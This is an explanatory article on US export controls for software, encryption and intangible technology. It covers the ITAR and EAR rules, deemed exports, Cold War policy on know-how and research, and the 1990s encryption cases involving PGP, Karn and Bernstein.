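# Export controls on software, encryption and intangible technology transfer

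## What export controls regulate and how code differs from goods

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain things to certain countries or people. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the tools and materials for making weapons, away from adversaries. Officials wrote the rules for physical goods that pass through ports with shipping papers. But much of what governments now want to withhold is information, such as designs, software and, most recently, AI models. Most of the difficulties with export controls arise because information can cross borders without passing through a port.

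### The working parts

In the United States, the State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications, as well as ordinary commercial products and some less sensitive military items.

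The State Department's rules, set out in the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), direct an exporter to start by comparing the item with the US Munitions List. A listed item is a "defense article" and needs the department's approval to leave the country, unless an exemption applies. An unlisted item may fall under the Commerce Department's controls, and an exporter in doubt can ask the State Department for a ruling. The buyer's intended use does not determine the classification, so a listed gunsight is still a defense article when a museum buys it.

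According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version current in August 2026, Commerce's EAR apply to all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere in the world, except those that another agency controls or that an exclusion covers. They also apply to certain foreign products made directly with US technology or in plants that depend on it, and to foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. The ITAR have no general allowance for small amounts of controlled content, so a listed part normally stays under State's control when built into a larger, unlisted product.

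An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a license. To find out whether it needs one, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories of items, each split into five groups. An entry's code gives its category and group. In 2B001, which covers certain machine tools, the 2 stands for materials processing and the B for production equipment. Software is in group D and technology in group E. Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a table called the Country Chart shows which reasons trigger a license requirement for each destination. This is list-based control, because the requirement follows from the item's technical description.

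If the chart calls for a license, the exporter applies to BIS for one or looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. A typical example is the exception for "unrestricted" technology and software. According to the legal database Casemine's *15 CFR 740.13* (2016), it covers items including bug fixes, mass-market software and the technology needed to operate equipment. A company that has lawfully sold a machine abroad can therefore usually send the operating instructions without applying for a license.

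End-use and end-user controls depend on what an item will be used for or who will use it, and they can cover products that the list does not restrict. For example, BIS restricts some components when the seller knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. It also regulates certain activities by Americans wherever they are, such as support for nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and some foreign military-intelligence bodies.

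Rules of this kind depend heavily on what the seller knew. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen. Such awareness can be inferred from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. Not asking questions therefore does not protect a seller who suspects that a customer is a front for a missile program.

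The EAR also apply to an item after it leaves the United States. An export sends the item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same foreign country. Each may need its own permission, so a buyer in Singapore may have to ask BIS before selling an American machine to another firm there.

Controls by one country do little if another country sells the same thing. Through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), the United States and 16 allies restricted strategic exports to what the committee called controlled countries until it disbanded on March 31, 1994. About 40 governments, including Russia's, have joined the Wassenaar Arrangement since its founding on July 12, 1996. It promotes openness and restraint in transfers of conventional arms and dual-use goods and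 technologies.

### Technology, code and publication

Both US regimes control information as well as objects, but they use different terms for the information. The EAR term is "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate or repair an item. It can take any form, including a drawing, a formula, a spoken explanation or what a visitor can work out by looking at a machine.

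Not all information about a controlled product is controlled, however. For many entries, technology is controlled only if it is "required", which BIS defines as peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. In its example, a product needs a license only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three manufacturing techniques together get the product to 399 MHz, and adding two more takes it past 400. Only the last two are "required" technology. This rule is sensible in principle, but the "required" know-how can be hard to isolate in a real engineering file.

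The ITAR term is "technical data". *Technical data*, a page of eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines this as information required for the design, production, operation, repair or modification of defense articles, together with software directly related to those articles and certain classified or secret-patent information. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

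Software exists as source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, which a computer produces by translating source code into instructions a machine can execute. Sending either form abroad is an export. Within the United States, showing controlled source code to a foreign person can also count as an export, while handing over the object code generally does not. This difference fits a concern with know-how, since a reader can learn from source code how a program works, whereas object code is mostly useful for running it.

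Under the EAR's published exclusion, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. The exclusion also covers drafts that a researcher submits for publication and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. BIS still controls some published encryption software and files that are ready for use in a machine that makes guns.

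ITAR defines its equivalent, "public domain", with an older-looking list of channels. The Federal Register text lists newsstands, bookstores, libraries, patents, second-class mail and conferences in the United States, but not the internet. Unlimited release in any other form requires approval from the responsible government department.

The exclusion has no counterpart for goods. A controlled machine tool stays controlled even if its maker sells it to everybody, whereas publishing an uncontroversial engineering paper more or less frees it from control. If a company instead keeps its research results proprietary, they come under the EAR.

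### What the physical model takes for granted

The EAR's vocabulary still reflects its origins in freight. BIS defines the "port of export" as the place where cargo is loaded onto the "exporting carrier", which travels by water, land or air. A "single shipment" is whatever moves at one time from one exporter to one consignee on one carrier. A traveler who temporarily takes an item abroad keeps "effective control" of it by holding on to it or locking it in a place such as a hotel safe. BIS even defines software as a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression".

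These terms are based on a model of trade in which an item crosses a border and can be counted, the recipient can be named, and the seller no longer has the item after the sale. This model fits a crate of machine parts, but every part of it fails for information.

Physical goods have to pass through a port, where an officer can stop them. Showing a design to a foreign engineer in a meeting room in Ohio can be an export even though nothing crosses the border. An email between two people in Chicago may pass through a server in another country without anyone abroad learning its contents. BIS therefore does not count sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the owner protects it with end-to-end encryption of a stated strength and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

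Counting doesn't work for files because they are so easy to copy. Officials can check whether a buyer licensed for three machines has three, but the recipient of one licensed file can, in practice, make as many copies as it likes. The rules still require some measurement. A foreign company that mixes controlled US technology into its own must calculate the US share by value before it can claim the 10 or 25 percent allowance, and must record whether its figures come from market prices or from estimates such as production costs. If a design has never been sold separately, its value will be partly guesswork.

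An exporter who ships goods to an address can easily name the recipient, but someone who posts a file on a public site doesn't know who will download it. Even a chosen recipient can pass on a design by talking. The State Department therefore restricts what recipients may do with technical data. According to the eCFR, data approved for one foreign user may not go to a national of another country without the department's prior written approval, so the foreign firm has to police conversations among its own staff.

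Finally, a seller who ships a machine no longer has it, but a seller who sends a design keeps a copy and can send it again. An inspector can visit a factory to see whether an exported machine is still there, so a mistaken export can be detected and, with luck, reversed. The State Department's end-use monitoring program, Blue Lantern, covers technical data as well as hardware, but no visit can establish that a file exists in only one place. A company can also let a customer use a machine without transferring anything.

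### One machine tool, four ways to share it

Suppose a company in Ohio makes a milling machine precise enough to fall under entry 2B001, and a customer lives in a country for which BIS requires a license.

If the company sells the machine abroad, the export is the shipment out of the United States. The company first applies for a license that names the buyer and the use, and waits for a decision. If the buyer later sends the machine to a third country, that is a reexport. If the buyer transfers it to another firm in the same country, that is an in-country transfer. Because the machine can be in only one place at a time, each of these events has a date and a location.

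Suppose the company emails the design file instead. BIS lists computer-aided design files as an example of technology, and an export includes any transmission out of the country "in any manner", so the company exports the file when it sends it. The file is controlled only to the extent that it contains the know-how that gives the machine its controlled precision, so drawings of the cabinet may need no license. If the company sends the file in the encrypted form described above, the transmission is not an export, and what matters is when the customer can read the file. If the company knows that a password or decryption key will open the file to someone without authorization, it therefore needs the same permission to hand over the password or key as to send the file itself.

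In the third case, the customer's engineer visits Ohio and an employee explains the design over a table. BIS calls this a "release", which occurs when an inspection reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the American national laboratory SLAC, adds hands-on training that involves technology for using controlled equipment. A casual look at the outside of the machine would reveal little, so it probably wouldn't be a release. The explanation is a release, and the law treats it as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency (a "deemed export"), even though the engineer is still in Ohio. If the engineer held a US green card, there would be no export. The law has to regulate the conversation because no one could intercept the knowledge afterwards, when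 the engineer flies home.

In the fourth case, the controlled machine tool stays in Ohio, and the company gives the customer a login to operate it from abroad. The customer uploads instructions and watches through a camera. If the screen shows no design information and the customer cannot download the control software, there may have been no release of technology. Under BIS's general definitions, there may also be no export of the machine. If the company mails out the finished parts, it has to classify them separately.

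Since December 2024, a software license key that lets a user run a piece of hardware has had the same classification as the hardware, so a company could need the same permission to send a customer the key as to send the hardware. It is much less clear whether this applies to an ordinary login to equipment that the company still controls. End-use rules may also apply if the company knows that the customer is making missile parts.

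If the machine had been a defense article, the ITAR would have offered a more direct way to control its remote use. The State Department controls "defense services", which include helping foreign persons operate or use defense articles. Under the ITAR text on the regulations website CustomsMobile, performing such a service for a foreign person is itself an export, whether it happens in the United States or abroad. The EAR have no general equivalent because they mostly regulate items, along with a limited set of activities. To reach the remote operator of a civilian machine, the Commerce Department would have to define use from abroad as an export or restrict the help the company may give to particular users or for particular purposes. Cloud computing later made this kind of remote use common.

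## Control of know-how and research, 1949 to 1985

The rules on technology and technical data grew out of laws about machines and materials. Before 1940 the United States had no legal means of stopping peacetime exports of militarily useful goods or information, according to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter in a 1987 National Academies study. American firms could sell almost anything to Germany and Japan until fighting broke out. In July 1940 Congress let the president restrict exports of munitions and of the tools and materials for making them. The Export Control Act of 1949 turned this emergency power into a peacetime system aimed at the Soviet Union and its allies, and it covered technical data as well as products.

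Technical data mattered more after the war because NATO planned to offset larger Soviet forces with better weapons rather than greater production. The Commerce Department's rules on technical data came to cover conversations with foreigners and foreign visitors' inspections of American equipment, much as the EAR's rules on releases do now. They also came to cover an American's use abroad of experience gained at home. General licenses, which worked like today's license exceptions, exempted most of this activity. One let anybody send public information anywhere. Another let companies send most proprietary data to non-communist countries, often after the recipient promised in writing not to pass it on.

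During the détente of the early 1970s, the United States and its allies approved the sale of major automotive and semiconductor plants to the Soviet Union. The buyer of a factory also learns how to manufacture, and the Pentagon began to ask how much knowledge the United States was giving away through its exports.

### The Bucy report

The Pentagon's research director put the question to the Defense Science Board, an advisory body, which appointed a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president at Texas Instruments. Its report was *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Four groups, made up mostly of company executives, studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. All four concluded that a country gains lasting capability from detailed knowledge of how to design and manufacture products. The buyer of a finished product gains only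 its use, and taking it apart rarely reveals how the maker currently builds it.

The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they work. Turnkey factories, which a seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest. Licenses with extensive teaching, joint ventures, continuing technical exchanges and training followed. Sales literature and trade exhibits ranked lowest, just below product sales without operating data. The task force suggested lifting controls on this bottom group.

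The top of the ranking differs from the bottom in how actively the seller helps. In an active relationship, the buyer asks for information, tries it out, runs into problems and returns with more questions, often for several years. The buyer also needs competent staff and a supporting industry, and the task force thought the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had both. Deals with the same name can teach the buyer very different amounts. A license may teach nothing if it grants only the legal right to use a patent, but it can transfer an entire production process if it comes with instructors.

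Bucy's group therefore wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export: large bodies of design and manufacturing information, products sold with sophisticated operating or maintenance instruction, and "keystone" equipment. A keystone machine is the one special machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary machines.

The task force also rejected a common compromise, in which the buyer promises to use an export only for civilian purposes. Such a promise might have some value for a product, but nobody can take back or contain know-how once someone has learned it. Some licenses for large computers also required the seller to keep staff on site and report monthly on how the customer used the machine. The task force doubted that these checks would reliably detect military use. Sellers had little reason to report their own customers, and running a large computer gave Soviet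 programmers experience they could apply to other work.

The task force based the ranking on expert judgment, since it did not trace what Soviet engineers had learned from particular deals, and called it "obviously arbitrary". But the four groups agreed closely. Their members came largely from companies that would gain from quicker approval of product sales but would lose business under tighter limits on teaching and turnkey plants.

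### Critical technologies and the first software controls

The Export Administration Act of 1979 wrote much of this argument into law. Congress told the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, with emphasis on the three kinds of export that Bucy's group had singled out. The aim was to control a few technologies strictly and lift controls on the rest. In 1976 the task force had complained that the Commerce Department's list was too long, and that officials handling more than 200 license requests a day gave product sales as much attention as deals that involved teaching.

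By 1982 the new Militarily Critical Technologies List covered about 700 pages. The Defense Department included technologies it thought had present or future use in military systems, and few advanced industrial technologies clearly fail that test. Some entries named specific hardware, while others described whole fields in generic terms. Because part of the list was secret, some exporters could not check whether it covered their data.

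Removing items from a control list also proved harder than adding them. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 1979 that the United States controlled 38 categories of industrial goods that its allies did not. Congress had ordered officials to review those categories during 1978, but they had not finished. Later rules called for decontrol of technologies that the Soviets could already get elsewhere, but Steve Gould, an analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, complained in *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* that the rules set no deadline. Officials also had little incentive to remove an item, because they risked blame if it turned up in a Soviet weapon, while exporters bore the cost of keeping it on the list.

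Software did not fit neatly into Bucy's scheme, because a program is a product but its source code is also a written record of know-how. Intangibles also posed a legal problem for COCOM, the allies' export control committee, because some members' laws let them control products but not data. A British minister told Parliament that COCOM first agreed to control software on July 12, 1984, in an agreement that also covered computers and telephone switching systems. The US Commerce Department published matching rules on December 31. According to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, these gave software its own entry on the US control list.

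The entry was harder to apply than to agree on. The UK Parliament (1984) heard in December that British officials had met the software industry twice and were still drawing up licensing arrangements. In the United States, people disagreed about the part of the deal that relaxed controls on computers embedded in other equipment. On one reading of the definition, the relaxation would have freed almost nothing, because manufacturers did not build their machines the way the definition required.

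### When teaching is the export

If teaching is the most effective way to transfer technology, a government that wants to control the transfer has to license speech. *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) tested how far such licensing could extend. Edler Industries, an American aerospace company, had agreed to give a French firm technical help and data for a tape-wrapping program. The State Department refused the export licenses, but the company sent the information anyway. According to Judge Ely of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, the trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a two-year sentence, suspended on condition that he serve ten weekends in custody.

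Edler argued that the First Amendment protected the technical advice, so the government could not require a license for it. The appeals court accepted part of the argument and kept the technical data rule but read it narrowly, as covering only data "significantly and directly related" to specific articles on the Munitions List. Where the data had both peaceful and military uses, the government also had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. On this reading, the rule regulated the conduct of helping a foreign firm obtain military equipment. The court ordered a new trial under that standard.

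The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) compared a contract like Edler's to a conspiracy. Someone who agrees to help rob a bank cannot claim free speech for the information he supplies, because his words are part of the crime. The paper conceded that the comparison was imperfect, because a French firm breaks no American law by making missile parts, but still argued that the government could require licenses for Americans who join in such work. It argued the same for technical data that a company hands out to promote a sale, since commercial speech gets less protection.

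The lawyers reached the opposite conclusion about a speaker who has no tie to any foreign enterprise and merely has reason to know that a listener might take the information abroad. They said that requiring that person to get permission in advance was presumptively unconstitutional, because it is a "prior restraint", which American courts almost never allow. Later that month the same office told the Commerce Department that its proposed data rules had a similar defect. The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* added that a law punishing harmful disclosures afterwards could reach much further than a licensing system.

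The *Edler* test is hard to reconcile with the Bucy report. The court made the foreign buyer's intention decisive for dual-use data, whereas Bucy's group thought a buyer's stated intentions were worthless as a control on know-how, since the buyer could change its mind after acquiring the knowledge. Justice Department lawyers recognized this difficulty in a footnote. They suggested that the danger comes from the technical capacity the exporter creates abroad, so the government might have the power to require a license for such help even when the recipient has no present plan to make arms.

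### The dispute over cryptography papers

The lawyers worried most about cases like that of the cryptographers, who wanted to publish to everyone and had no foreign customer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had long dominated the field. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", and Hellman's group planned to present further work at a symposium at Cornell on October 10, 1977, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS).

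Before the meeting, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, received a letter warning that the papers might expose it and the speakers to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the society went ahead. Faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them legally, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

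In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

The NSA had good reason to worry that a published cryptographic method could give foreign governments codes the agency couldn't break, or alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. Publication could also endanger American codes, which stayed in service for decades. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing equipment to last through 2030. But secrecy could also damage security, because American banks and businesses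 increasingly needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage.

The American Council on Education set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel to find a compromise. The members rejected compulsory review, partly because they lacked security clearances and so could not judge the NSA's case for secrecy. They proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes and would explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee, whose decision would not be binding. Only Davida dissented, because he thought voluntary review could lead to compulsory review.

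By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. These figures show that review could work with cooperative authors, but not what would happen if an author refused to take part. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would reach a journal before the agency could respond. Wallerstein also doubted that the system would work in other fields, since cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and one government agency with the expertise to judge them.

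### The Corson panel and fundamental research

Officials had also used the technical data rules to restrict papers in other fields at open scientific meetings inside the United States, as the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell.

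In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), Corson's panel accepted much of the government's case, including that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology with direct military uses and that some Soviet exchange visitors had intelligence assignments. But the panel found a strong consensus that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss. Its main worry about campuses was that visitors learn more from working on a research project for a long time than from reading the published results, a concern similar to Bucy's.

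Controls on publication also harmed security. American military technology depended on scientists who could read and criticize one another's work, and on universities that attracted talented people from around the world. A determined Soviet effort could still obtain the same information through other channels, some outside American jurisdiction. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through better research, to security by secrecy.

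It recommended against restricting university research unless the technology involved met all four of these conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviets a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source, apart from friendly countries with equally secure controls.

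Research that met all four might deserve classification, the government's formal secrecy system. For a small "gray area" where classification would go too far, the panel allowed two contract terms. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from working directly on a project it funded, and it could ask for 60 days to propose changes to a manuscript but could not impose them. The panel did not want officials to use the EAR or ITAR for this purpose, and it noted that universities had no practical way to monitor where information and people went.

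On September 21, 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results organizations ordinarily restrict for commercial or security reasons.

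Corson's criteria depended on how dangerous a technology was, but the directive's test is whether researchers doing that kind of work normally share their results. A worrying result from an ordinary university project therefore counts as fundamental research, and a company's secret production recipe doesn't, even if it is harmless. The test is easier to apply because nobody has to predict what the Soviets could do with a finding.

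The directive also left out Corson's gray area. If federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory needs control, the agency paying for it is supposed to classify it, and to consider doing so before awarding the grant. Unclassified work should stay unrestricted. Physicists welcomed the policy, and the editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called it a milestone in a debate that had begun with the Bucy report. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that it contained a loophole. The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and the EAR and ITAR are both based on statutes.

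## Encryption as a munition: the rules and the court cases, 1991 to 2000

The exception for statutes in President Reagan's 1985 directive mattered most in cryptography. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president decides what belongs on the US Munitions List, and in the early 1990s the list included software that could keep information secret. A programmer who put an encryption program on the internet therefore risked exporting a munition without a license, even if the program was free and the programmer had no foreign customers.

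### Why software was on a list of weapons

Encryption makes a message readable only to someone with the right key. For most of its history, its main users were governments and armies. In a sworn statement that appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official said that foreign forces had used encryption on battlefields, ships and submarines, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too. The government wanted to protect its ability to eavesdrop, and the spread of strong encryption products abroad would make it harder to read messages that mattered to US security.

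According to the text in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the munitions list covered cryptographic software with "the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". A program for private email could therefore qualify even if it was not designed for military use. Body armor counted only if it had been specifically designed, modified or equipped for military use.

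If the State Department ruled that the list covered a product, the exporter needed a license, and officials could consider where the product was going, who would get it and why. Some companies had broader arrangements for supplying distributors and warehouses abroad. In 1989, Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's designations, although exporters could still bring constitutional claims.

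The government maintained that the ITAR's public domain exemption covered only technical data. It classed cryptographic software as a defense article, like a tank, so a program stayed on the Munitions List even if it had been published and anyone could get a copy. This classification also made *Edler* less useful to programmers, because in that case the Ninth Circuit had narrowed only the technical data rule.

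Software companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary commercial programs, and in 1992 the government gave them a faster route to export. A note on the munitions list provided for moving mass-market software to the Commerce Department's list if its encryption met certain criteria. In practice, this meant using short, 40-bit keys. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. An eavesdropper with enough computing power can try them all. By the end of 1996, officials offered a seven-day review for 40-bit mass-market software, according to the preamble to that year's new rules in the Federal Register (1996).

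### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. In 1991 a Senate bill included a nonbinding provision favoring "trap doors" that would let the government read anyone's encrypted messages, and Zimmermann wanted Americans to have strong encryption before Congress could restrict it.

Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalled sending the first version of PGP to two friends on June 5, 1991. One posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists with users worldwide. The other, Kelly Goen, uploaded it to a Usenet newsgroup that distributed source code. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the posting "US only", but readers in other countries could still copy it.

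PGP soon spread abroad. In *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993), Zimmermann told a House subcommittee that it had spread "organically" since its release in the United States, and asked for a change in export policy. By then federal prosecutors in San Jose were investigating its export. They dropped the case on January 11, 1996, after about three years. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), Zimmermann had maintained throughout that he did not put the software on the internet himself.

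The prosecutor, William Keane, gave no reason for dropping the case against Zimmermann. *Zimmermann case dropped*, in The Irish Times, reports that Keane emphasized the law had not changed, while Zimmermann's lawyer said his client had never intentionally exported the program and had only given it to friends. No court considered whether someone who posts a file, or hands it to a friend who posts it, has exported it, so other programmers learned only that they might face a long investigation.

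### The book and the disk

Philip Karn, another software engineer, brought part of the question to court after asking the State Department about the same code in two forms. In February 1994 he asked whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code for several encryption algorithms. The department answered on March 2 that the ITAR did not cover the book, but that this ruling did not extend to disks. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the book's source code. The department classified the disk as a defense article and rejected two internal appeals, the second in June 1995. Karn sued that September.

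Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in March 1996 and refused to review the classification of Karn's disk. Karn had argued that Congress barred review only of the decision to put a category on the list, so a court could still decide whether his disk belonged in that category. Richey thought this reading would let every disappointed exporter sue.

On the First Amendment claim, Richey assumed without deciding that the code was speech. The government said it was regulating the code because machine-readable code would help foreign intelligence targets hide their communications. Since this reason had nothing to do with the ideas in the code, Richey applied the more lenient *O'Brien* test, named after a 1968 Supreme Court decision upholding a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, the government needed the constitutional power to make the rule, and the rule had to further an important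 interest without restricting speech more than that interest required.

Karn's strongest argument was that the control achieved nothing, because the algorithms were already available abroad and anyone could type in the code from the book. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy judgment, which he would not second-guess. He also thought it obvious that controls reduced the number of cryptographic products available to foreign intelligence services. He justified treating the book and the disk differently by citing Karn's concession that using the printed code took more time and effort. That extra effort would be a small obstacle for a foreign government, but the legal standard required only a rational distinction.

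Karn appealed. While the appeal was pending, the government moved civilian encryption to a different set of rules, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court.

### The move to the Commerce Department

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered encryption items moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) made the change on December 30 for everything except products designed or adapted specifically for military use. Civilian encryption was formally no longer a munition, but it did not become an ordinary dual-use product, because Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), attached special conditions.

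Officials normally had to consider whether foreign buyers could get comparable products elsewhere, but Clinton removed that requirement for encryption. He determined that exports could do harm even where foreign equivalents were available, and that a court could not examine the facts about availability without risking the exposure of classified information. Karn had already lost on this issue. Clinton also gave the Justice Department a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption exports.

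The order also responded to the free speech lawsuits. It directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it might contain, and therefore never to treat it as "technology", the EAR's term for know-how. The government hoped this would let it regulate a program like a piece of hardware.

The Bureau of Export Administration (1996), as BIS was then called, wrote the conditions into the EAR. Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada unless an exception applied. Encryption software did not qualify for the exclusion for published material or the exemptions for fundamental research and university teaching. A foreign product containing any controlled American encryption code, however little, remained subject to the EAR. Americans also needed a license to give certain technical help to foreigners developing encryption.

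The distinction between Karn's book and his disk became a written rule, under which printed source code could be exported freely but the same code on a disk or CD-ROM could not. Because a scanner could convert print to electronic text, the bureau reserved the option of controlling printed code that was easy to scan. Officials said the transfer involved "no new curtailment of exports" because it continued the existing controls.

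### Stronger exports in return for key recovery

The administration also used export permission under the 1996 rules as a bargaining tool to get companies to sell "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. In one version, known as key escrow, an outside agent holds the information needed to decrypt the data. The administration planned a worldwide network of such agents.

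To encourage key recovery, the bureau created License Exception KMI, short for key management infrastructure. A company could export key recovery products to all but seven countries after a one-time review. The company had to name an agent acceptable to the bureau, and an agent who broke the agreed rules for holding keys would violate the EAR.

For two years starting in January 1997, companies without a key recovery product could export encryption with keys of up to 56 bits. This was the key length used by the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government had adopted. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Each company had to submit a business plan explaining how it would develop or market key recovery products. The bureau considered the scale of the company's research, its marketing plans and how soon it would identify a key recovery agent. Permission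 lasted six months at a time, and renewal depended on meeting the milestones in the plan. Companies also had to report the quantities they shipped and, where available, the names of the users.

Export officials ordinarily ask whether a particular shipment to a particular customer would do harm. Here they allowed exports of a product with no recovery feature if its maker promised to work on products that had one. The condition was awkward to enforce because officials had to judge whether a company was making a good-faith effort to create a market that did not yet exist. When the two years ended, companies could keep supporting existing customers and sell them additional copies in proportion to what they already had.

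### When posting is an export

Under the 1996 rules, a person could export encryption software by making it available on a website, bulletin board or file server that people abroad could reach, even if nobody abroad downloaded it. Exporting had traditionally meant sending something to somebody. The 1996 definition covered both source code and object code.

The host could avoid making an export by taking precautions "adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer" of the code abroad. The system had to check the address of every computer requesting a copy to verify that it was in the United States. It also had to warn everyone requesting a copy that the software was subject to export controls and that they could not export it without a license, and they had to confirm that they understood. A host who wanted to use other precautions needed the bureau's written approval.

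Goen's "US only" label would not have been enough, and a Usenet group had no practical way to run these checks. Even on a website, only the first precaution, the address check, tested anything, since the others relied on the downloader's honesty. The address check showed where a computer was but little about who was using it, so it would have let through a foreign visitor in Boston and blocked an American in Paris.

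For encryption software, the definition of an export excluded releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, except transfers to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. A foreign visitor's download in Boston was therefore arguably not an export. The Ninth Circuit later described the definition more broadly, as also covering internet access by foreign nationals within the country.

### Daniel Bernstein and Snuffle

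As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a point about the Munitions List. The list controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output from which nobody can practically recover the input. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily turn a published hash function into an encryption system. Snuffle showed how to do this. Its source code took up fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function.

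Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish the Snuffle source code, a paper about Snuffle and a set of instructions in English. The department replied that he needed a license for each, and it dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. Justice Department lawyers had worried in 1981 about speakers like him, who had no foreign partner and wanted to publish to everyone.

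Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 she held that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the State Department's licensing rules for encryption were an unlawful prior restraint. The Commerce Department's rules took effect three weeks later. Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge them, and in 1997 she struck them down too, although her order did not take effect while the government appealed.

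On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district court's decision in Bernstein's favor by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher first said that Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing system without applying for a license if the system gave officials too much discretion and was closely enough connected to expression. The discretion was easy to show, because officials could refuse any license they thought inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

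Whether source code counts as expression was a harder question. Fletcher pointed out that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it directly. Cryptographers used it much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test. The government answered that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can make a computer do something without conveying anything to the user. Fletcher thought this argument would remove all constitutional protection from expression that had even the slightest "direct functionality". She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech.

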